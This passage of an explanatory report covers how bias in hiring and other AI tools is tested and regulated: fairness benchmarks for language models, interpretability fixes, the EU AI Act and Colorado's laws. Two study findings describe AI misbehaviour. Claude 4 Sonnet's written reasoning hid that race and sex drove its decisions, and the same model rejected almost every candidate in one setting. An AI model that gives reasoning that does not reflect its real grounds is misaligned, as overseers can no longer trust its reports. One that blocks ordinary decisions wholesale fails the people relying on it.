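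Litigants have gained less. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* need data on individual jobs, which a New York audit might not supply. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for, so a rejected applicant could not show that a low ratio applied to the job they wanted. A low ratio could still give a lawyer grounds to ask for the underlying records.

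Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing old results. It would not end null compliance unless the city also checked employers' claims that their tools fall outside the law.

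## Testing chatbots and AI agents for discrimination

New York's audit rules are written for tools that give each applicant a score or a yes or no. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead produce text on almost any subject. Assessors ask them questions that invite a stereotype, have them make decisions about people who differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and compare their replies in real conversations. Recent models do well on simple versions of these tests. But when two researchers added ordinary details about the employer to a hiring test in 2025, models that had passed began to favour some groups by up to 12 percentage points.

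### Why a chatbot has no error rate

Unlike the invented bank's model, a general-purpose language model has no single task, no known set of applicants and no outcome that would show whether each prediction was right. Users can ask it for anything, so there is no list of applicants from which to calculate selection rates. Many requests also have no single correct answer, as with image generators. Two replies can give the same advice but differ in how confident or friendly they sound, and a confusion matrix doesn't record that difference.

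Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The product people use also contains hidden instructions and filters that refuse some requests. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness therefore depends partly on the whole product, so a test of the model alone may not reflect what users get.

### Questions that invite a stereotype

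The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the problem of open-ended output by using multiple-choice questions. Each question comes in an ambiguous version, which lacks the information needed to answer it, and a clear version, which supplies it. An invented example in the same style:

| | Ambiguous version | Clear version |
|---|---|---|
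| Text | A Black customer and a white customer were in a shop when some stock disappeared. | The same, plus: a camera showed the white customer putting it in a bag. |
| Question | Who stole the merchandise? | Who stole the merchandise? |
| Correct answer | Cannot be determined | The white customer |

For the clear version, the bias score is:

bias (clear) = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

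The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no lean either way. For example, a model might answer 1,000 clear questions and name someone every time. Half of the questions have a correct answer that fits the stereotype, and the model gets 96% of those right and 88% of the others. In total, 540 of its answers fit the stereotype (480 correct and 60 wrong), so its score is 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08.

In the ambiguous version, any answer that names a person is a guess. The score uses the same formula but multiplies the result by the error rate, because a model that guesses often does more harm:

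bias (ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1]

If a model correctly declines to choose in 960 of 1,000 cases, and 30 of its 40 guesses fit the stereotype, the score is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is close to zero even though three-quarters of the guesses were stereotyped. With only 40 guesses, the 0.5 is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

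In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on BBQ's intersectional questions. The models usually recognised that the ambiguous questions had no answer, which left few guesses to analyse.

When clear questions combined race with wealth or poverty, the models were more accurate if the correct answer fitted the stereotype. When they combined race with gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. Averaging the results from both sets could hide these patterns. The models also differed in how consistently they answered when given the same questions again. No model was both fair and reliable across all the settings.

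### Hiring decisions with the name swapped

A model that avoids stereotypes in a quiz may still favour some groups when it makes decisions. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They varied a person's age, sex and race across 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Telling the model not to discriminate greatly reduced these gaps.

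*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in conditions closer to real hiring. The researchers used scenarios from the Anthropic study and real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the person. Every test included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. The researchers then added the name, location and published culture statement of a real company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

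| Setting, with instructions against bias throughout | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| No company details, four open models | 2 points or less |
| Details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| Details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, but the model explains its reasoning before it decides | No measurable gap |
| The same, with reasoning and a limit to the top 10% | The gap returns |

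The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The figures in the table are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. Asking for reasoning removed the bias in one setting but not in a slightly different one, so an employer could not have predicted from a simple test how its own system would behave.

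Removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. University affiliation can also signal prestige or location, but a correction aimed at race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the cause.

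Reading the models' explanations did not help detect discrimination either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but none of its written reasoning mentioned race or sex.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused this, but the bias persisted after they deleted those statements. A reader of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a forum post about the results, objected that AI developers might want a bias in this direction, in which case it would not be a failure of their training. But the models considered race and sex despite explicit instructions not to. An employer that relied on these models could face a disparate treatment claim whichever group benefited.

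Other studies have found different patterns. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which Black women's names drew the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates, and another with about 361,000 CVs in which the direction of the disparities varied. The direction Karvonen and Marks found may therefore not hold for other models or tasks. Their tests also left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally supply.

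### Verdicts on call-centre workers

Employers also use language models to assess people they have already hired. Supervisors at call centres typically review less than 5% of calls, whereas a model can answer questions about every transcript, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. The answers can affect pay and promotion.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed one thing at a time about the worker or the call:

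- Identity, such as a name that suggested a different sex, ethnicity or religion, or a mention of a disability.
- Background information, such as past scores, notes from earlier coaching or the time of the call.
- Style, such as how formal or polite the worker was.

Another model checked that each altered transcript kept its original meaning. The researchers then calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model being tested gave opposite verdicts. Averaged over all the changes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least consistent.

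Changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity flipped about 6% of verdicts on average. Adding cues in the worker's speech, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to almost 10%. Coaching notes had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. A note that someone needs more empathy doesn't show whether they greeted this customer, but if it affects the verdict, one unfair assessment could lead to another.

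The range of 5.4% to 13.0% includes changes unrelated to any protected characteristic, such as the time of the call, so it is not a rate of discrimination. A flip rate also does not show direction. The invented bank's 50 mismatches in 1,000 pairs would give a rate of 5% whether they mostly favoured one group or were evenly split.

Some flips also happen by chance. If a model answers "yes" to a transcript 95% of the time, two runs on the same text will disagree in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. An assessor therefore has to run the unchanged transcript more than once and compare how often the answer flips between those runs with how often it flips when the transcript is changed.

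### Separating an agent's bias from its noise

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as advancing a job applicant to the next stage, instead of only answering questions. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test whether models discriminate in such decisions, and designed it around random variation. They invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and gave each profile six names, each suggesting a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. A model then decided on each version and scored it.

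The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, so a wider gap among six scores than between two runs is not by itself evidence of bias. The researchers overlooked this in their first draft, and other assessors could easily make the same mistake. They found that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs on the same profile, which looked like strong evidence of bias.

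Suppose that a model's scores for the same applicant vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and names make no difference. Two scores will differ by 5.6 points on average (1.128 × 5), while the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores will average 12.7 points (2.534 × 5). The second figure is 2.25 times the first even without bias, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from the method.

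The corrected study covers 7,909 decisions by four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. To test for a consistent pattern, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced group averages as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for multiple tests, 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions showed a difference. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names got the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

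In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's, an impact ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. But there were only 24 profiles, each run twice, so the gap is between 24 and 31 approvals out of 48. Each group also had only five names, so the test cannot separate the effect of race and gender from the effect of particular names. The results suggest that a small difference exists, but they are weaker evidence of its cause or its size in real hiring.

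Morla and colleagues expected bias to grow as they gave the models more elaborate instructions, such as to reason step by step, imagine a debate between two reviewers or request more information, but they found no such trend. However, each test was a single call to a model, with no searches, tools or collaboration between agents, so the benchmark cannot show whether bias accumulates over a long task. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which the group showed bias that could not be traced to any one agent.

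### Real conversations and the tone of replies

Tests with invented scenarios do not show how often bias appears in ordinary use. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, published in 2024 by researchers at OpenAI, used real requests from users of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers compared its replies when the name suggested a different gender or race. A second language model compared the replies and looked for harmful stereotypes, which let the researchers study a very large number of conversations without reading them.

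The study found no overall difference in quality. Less than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Stereotypes were most common in long, open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The second model's judgements agreed with human ratings more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results for race are less certain. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the study because they do not have the conversations.

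Replies that contain no stereotype can still differ in tone. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked two models for career advice, using 30 requests and eight descriptions of the user, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". That made 240 replies per model. Neither model refused any request. To measure how cautious each reply was, the researchers counted words such as "might" and "could":

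hedging rate = 100 × hedging words / all words

A 150-word reply with three hedging words has a rate of 2 per 100 words. GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, while LLaMA 3.1's tone varied more widely between groups in how positive or negative it was. People who get more cautious advice may be less willing to act on it, though the study measured only the wording, not the quality of the advice.

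Users rarely introduce themselves with their age, sex and immigration status, so the differences may be smaller in practice. The descriptions could also justify different advice, for example if an immigrant's visa limits which jobs they can take. And both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### What training and instructions can do

Developers can try to reduce bias during training. OpenAI's study of names found that the later stages of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its replies, significantly reduced harmful stereotypes. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also found lower flip rates in larger models with more of this training, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of size. They found that accuracy was not a reliable guide to fairness. Training has not removed the problem, since the commercial models in Karvonen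 and Marks's study had been through these stages and still showed bias.

Instructions to avoid bias take less work, and anyone who uses a model can add them. They worked in Anthropic's 2023 study, failed when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, and brought only modest improvements in the call-centre tests. They can fail because, according to *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, they rely on the model's own implicit understanding of bias. A model that does not connect an alumni network with race may leave that bias uncorrected.

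### Editing a model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to stop models from using race and sex at all. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Concepts often correspond to a particular direction in these numbers, much as north corresponds to a direction on a map. The method works as follows for race, and in the same way for sex:

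1. The researchers run the model on texts that are alike except for signs of race, and average the internal numbers for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that represents race.
3. They calculate how far each group's average lies along that direction and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. Whenever the model processes a new CV, they move its internal numbers *v* to the midpoint:

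v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of the text along the direction. Suppose texts with white-sounding names average 4 and those with Black-sounding names average 2. The midpoint is 3, so a CV at 3.8 and one at 2.1 both move to 3. Everything else in their numbers stays the same, and the model can no longer use this direction to tell the two apart.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It worked on real CVs even though the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios. It also reduced the bias linked to universities. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by others that roughly halved the bias in two small models but did not carry over well to new prompt formats.

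Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The main obstacle is that an employer renting a commercial model over the internet cannot change its internal numbers, so only the developer could apply the method. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, with two races and two sexes, and did not compare it with additional training. Related methods are at an early stage. *Fairness Pruning* describes a way to find individual neurons that react to demographic details in models of up to 3 billion parameters, as groundwork for later corrections.

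### Checking replies before users see them

A company can also add a check between the model and the user. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027) built a system in which one model writes a reply and a second checks it against 15 rules, such as a ban on degrading content about protected groups. They derived the rules from policies published by OpenAI and Anthropic. If the second model finds a violation, a third rewrites the reply and the second checks it again.

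All eight versions of the system ended with replies that complied with the rules. But the rewriting continued until the judge approved, so this result mainly shows that the process finished. Someone other than the judge would have to assess whether the replies had become fairer.

This kind of check would also miss most of the bias in the hiring tests. The judge is given one reply at a time, without the user's request. A polite rejection of a white man's CV breaks no rule, and an assessor can detect the bias only by comparing the rejection with the decision on an identical CV under another name. A system could make that comparison by running each CV under several names and sending any mismatch to a human, but this would multiply the computing cost and would not catch bias that works through proxies such as the applicant's university.

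### One model, opposite verdicts

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that unfairness in such models persists mainly because assessments are not comparable. To illustrate, they had one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording and settings and repeated the requests, which produced 3,200 texts. They counted the model as failing for a group if more than 5% of that group's texts contained a stereotyped keyword. The model failed for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none when it wrote a human resources memo.

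This example tests whether the model uses stereotypes, not whether it treats groups differently, so it supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. A model that stereotyped all four groups equally would fail for every one. When the researchers pooled the four kinds of text, the largest gap between groups on any measure was six percentage points. The result also depends on the cut-off. Each group had 200 texts of each kind, so the model would fail with 11 stereotyped texts and pass with 9. Karvonen and Marks's results are stronger evidence for the argument because they measured the gap between groups, which grew from almost nothing to 11 points when only the surrounding details changed.

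The way an assessor handles refusals can be just as decisive. Imagine a chatbot that gets 1,000 requests for a story about a Christian manager and 1,000 for one about a Muslim manager:

| | Christian manager | Muslim manager |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 20 | 200 |
| Stories written | 980 | 800 |
| Stories with a stereotype | 49 | 40 |
| Stereotypes as a share of stories | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Stereotypes as a share of requests | 4.9% | 4.0% |
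| Requests that led to a story without a stereotype | 93.1% | 76.0% |

The result depends on how the assessor treats refusals. Many assessors discard them, and here they would find no difference between the groups. An assessor who counts stereotypes per request would find that the chatbot treats Muslims slightly better, but one who counts how often users get what they wanted would find that it serves requests about Muslims much worse. A developer could change the result by making its filter stricter, which would turn stereotypes into refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research in which refusal rates differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation, though the career advice study had no refusals.

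The number of failures an assessor finds also depends on how they generate the test prompts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a tool that varies the wording and purpose of the prompts. On three models, the tool detected up to 60% more violations than an existing method.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same model can write stereotyped stories and neutral memos. A publisher should care about the stories, and a human resources department about the memos. As with COMPAS, the disagreement is partly about which question to ask, and an assessor who knows how people will use the system can rule out many of the possible questions.

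Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards" for general-purpose models, because nobody knows all the uses of these models in advance. Developers would state which prompts, groups and metrics they used, how they treated refusals and how much the results varied. Others could then repeat a test and see what it did not cover, but developers could still choose the prompts on which their models do best.

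### What developers' own reports contain

AI companies usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a model. According to Vladimirova and colleagues, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 (2025) mentions a test on BBQ, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) focuses on safety and review processes. The report on DeepSeek 3, a Chinese model, contains little or nothing on bias. The researchers find that such documents rarely require tests with swapped identities, results for combined groups or refusal rates by group, and that they describe the tests too briefly to allow comparison between models.

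Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) also reports BBQ results. In one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than others with the same CVs. BBQ was not designed to detect this, because interview decisions don't have a correct answer as BBQ's clear questions do. An employer that builds a hiring tool on such a model therefore can't rely on the developer's score and has to run paired tests on the finished tool, with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs.

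## The EU AI Act and Colorado's repealed law: bias testing as a legal duty

Few laws make an employer run such tests before it uses a hiring tool. In 2024 the European Union and the US state of Colorado each passed a law that would make the developers and users of AI systems look for bias in advance. Colorado repealed its law in May 2026, before it took effect, and will instead give people notice of automated decisions and a chance to have a human review them. The EU kept its testing duties but postponed them until at least December 2027. Its AI Act does not say how large a disparity is too large, and a draft technical standard leaves that decision to developers.

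### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's bias provisions apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and welfare. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for most Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, blames the delay on pressure from industry and Germany in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare without the technical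 standards, which were late.

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt, because Article 111 exempts a tool already on the market before the deadline until its developer significantly changes its design. Tools meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change.

### What developers must check in their data

Article 10 covers three kinds of data. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, developers use training data to set the model's internal numbers, validation data to help tune its settings, and testing data to check the system independently before it goes on sale. If a system does not learn from data, only the testing data have to meet the requirements.

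The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* addresses several faults that appeared in earlier cases:

| What the developer must do | A fault of this kind |
|---|---|
| State what the data are supposed to measure | The hospital score used spending to stand in for illness |
| Use data with suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will affect | Test collections for face analysis contained few darker-skinned women |
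| Take account of the setting in which people will use the system | Amsterdam trained its model on cases that officials had already picked out |
| Identify gaps in the data and how to address them | Lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid |
| Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them | Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged too many migrants |

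Data need only be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article sets no method for measuring bias and no limit on how much may remain. It also does not specify how finely a vendor must divide its tests, for example whether a company like Pymetrics would need separate test data for each job.

Article 10 covers data, but a model can be more biased than the data it learned from. One way this happens is through feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Article 15 accuracy robustness and cybersecurity* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate these loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible, and to take measures against any that remain.

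The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates the rule with a hiring assistant. If the tool learns from the performance of the people an employer hires but starts by rejecting most older applicants, it will collect hardly any evidence that older applicants would have done well. The developer could break the loop by having the employer also interview a few randomly chosen applicants the tool rejected.

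A vendor that freezes its model and releases a new version every year could argue that this part of Article 15 doesn't apply, even though each new version is trained on the old one's decisions. Article 10 would still apply, because it requires developers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To test for racial bias, a developer has to know or estimate people's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so developers can test for sex and age bias more easily.

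The original AI Act gave developers of high-risk systems a limited exception. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a, which appears in full in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the developer must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
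- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have worked.

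The Omnibus extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to check a tool it had bought for bias. The article permits these newly covered groups to use such data but does not oblige them to look for bias.

EDRi argues that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. According to an article on Mondaq, EU data protection authorities recommended, while the proposal was under discussion, limiting the exception to cases where the potential harm from bias was serious enough. The final text partly reflects this, because it allows the exception only where using the data is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

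Two of the safeguards could hinder good assessments. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to send tests to the company and receive only totals, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam. A developer that deletes the data after correcting a bias will need to collect it again to check whether the correction lasted.

### Who must assess the effects on people's rights

Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems that score people's credit or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city that scores job applicants therefore has to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool doesn't.

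The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, how often and for how long. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms it could do them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

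None of this requires the organisation to measure anything, so Amsterdam could have described the risk to migrants accurately without running the tests that revealed it. The article lets organisations rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the system's developer. It also lets them build on the separate assessment that data protection law requires, and EDRi worries that this could narrow the exercise to privacy.

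On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. It is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### A standard that leaves the metric open

Developers will get most of their instructions on bias testing from prEN 18283, a technical standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. If a developer follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 of the Act presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Developers may choose another method, but they must then show that it is adequate.

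The standard matters more because no outsider will check most Annex III systems before they go on sale. As Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the developers of most hiring, credit, education and welfare systems assess their own compliance.

The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, a developer must:

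1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerated error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's outputs. The draft only recommends testing the outcomes in real use.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

The draft acknowledges that a system can't do its best on every fairness metric at once, and it fixes neither a metric nor a threshold. To see how much this leaves to the developer, take Napolitano's example of 100 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 50 and 20 are qualified. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others in each group:

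| | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 | |
| Error rates (false positive, false negative) | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% | Equal |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% | Impact ratio of 0.53 |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% | Unequal |

A developer would report a perfect result if it tested the tool for equalised odds, but the same tool would fail a test for demographic parity unless the tolerance were very large.

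A metric that suits a medical test may not suit a job application, which is a good argument for leaving the choice of metric open. But regulators could set a metric for one use without setting it for all, as the US Justice Department did when it agreed with Meta on limits to variance.

Setting tolerances in advance should stop developers from adjusting them to fit the results. It helps less if they have already tested the model informally and know which metric it will pass.

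The draft is also limited to bias that the developer and user did not want "according to their specification of the AI system", as the German standards body DIN states on its page about the draft, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The hospital score met its specification, so the developer of a similar system could argue that the system's disparity falls outside the standard, though the system would still have to meet Article 10.

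People a system rejects will not see its bias profile, because only the developer and the authorities have it. Napolitano argues that rejected people should be able to learn which kind of fairness the developer chose and what it considered acceptable. The drafting of standards is also partly closed, because projects are confidential while in progress, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness.

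The bias standard may be finished only shortly before the December deadline. A related draft on quality management failed its first vote among national standards bodies and attracted 1,288 comments. The EU cited the finished version on 14 October 2026, eight and a half months after the comment period closed in late January. If comments on the bias draft close in early 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, developers will have the final version only weeks before the deadline.

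### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 Act came closer than the EU's to making users of AI responsible for finding bias. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Users also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. Developers and users had to tell the state attorney general about discrimination they discovered.

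Like the EU Act, Colorado's repealed law set no metric or threshold. A company could help show that it had taken reasonable care by following the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed Colorado's law, and he later supported an attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. In 2025 the state's lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite and only postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. That December, a federal executive order singled out the law as one that might force AI models to produce false results to avoid disparities between groups. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original law, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April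 2026, claiming that the law violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case.

The federal argument would be strong against a law that required equal selection rates, because even a perfect predictor may select groups at different rates. Colorado's Act required only reasonable care, but a company unsure what a court would consider reasonable might have equalised its results to be safe.

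### Notice and human review instead

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the 2024 Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, a company has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role. People can ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

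The new law is broader than the old one in some ways. It covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, so it would probably cover a CV score that counts for 10%, which New York's audit law would not. Goodwin notes that the new law also removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. But it excludes advertising, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists fraud prevention among the other exclusions. The law would therefore not cover a tool like Meta's ad delivery system, and it might not cover a welfare fraud check.

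Critics of the 2024 Act said its paperwork would stifle innovation. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, conceded that the first was "pretty aggressive". EPIC objects that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements and gives individuals no right to sue under it.

Goodwin expects companies to keep testing anyway, because the law divides liability for discrimination by fault. If an employer uses a tool as intended and the tool influences a discriminatory decision, the developer can be liable for its share. The employer is liable for its own decisions and for uses the developer did not intend. Neither can shift its liability to the other by contract, so each has a reason to collect evidence that it was careful.

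That incentive works only if someone brings a claim, and a rejected applicant can't tell from a single decision whether selection rates differ. Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, told CBS News that he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got it two weeks later when he applied as James. This was a counterfactual test with one pair of applications, and the law he sponsored doesn't require companies to run such tests on a larger scale.

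Human review may not help much either, since doctors corrected little of the bias in the hospital score.

### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores CVs, and a private employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Their main duties would be:

| | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Colorado's 2024 Act, which never applied | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
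| Developer: bias | Examine the data, reduce bias and document the work | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; report any it finds | No duty to test |
| Developer: information for the employer | Instructions for use, including accuracy levels | Intended uses, data, testing and risks | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and important updates |
| Employer: before use | Assign competent people to oversee the tool; inform staff representatives and applicants | Set up a risk programme, assess the tool's impact and inform applicants | Inform applicants |
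| Employer: during use | Monitor the tool, keep its logs and report risks | Review the tool every year for discrimination | Keep records for three years |
| Employer: after a rejection | Explain the tool's role if the applicant asks | Explain the decision, allow corrections and offer an appeal | Explain within 30 days, allow corrections and offer human review where reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

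The employer's duties in the EU column come mainly from Article 26. Napolitano notes that developers can declare an Annex III system not to be high-risk. This vendor probably couldn't, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

The EU employer has to monitor the tool but does not have to calculate selection rates for its own applicants, and the developer, which has to test for bias, may never see those applicants. At Pymetrics, models that had passed the vendor's tests produced disparities among actual applicants. Article 26 requires employers to follow the developer's instructions, so the developer could close this gap by instructing them to check selection rates for each job.

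Colorado's 2024 Act would have given the job to the employer, but under the new law neither company has to do it. Until 2030, the attorney general must also normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Other duties now in force or on the way

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper, they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, and they let people opt out unless the company offers an appeal to a human. The state's employment rules, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias but don't require testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, and its law forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected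 group.

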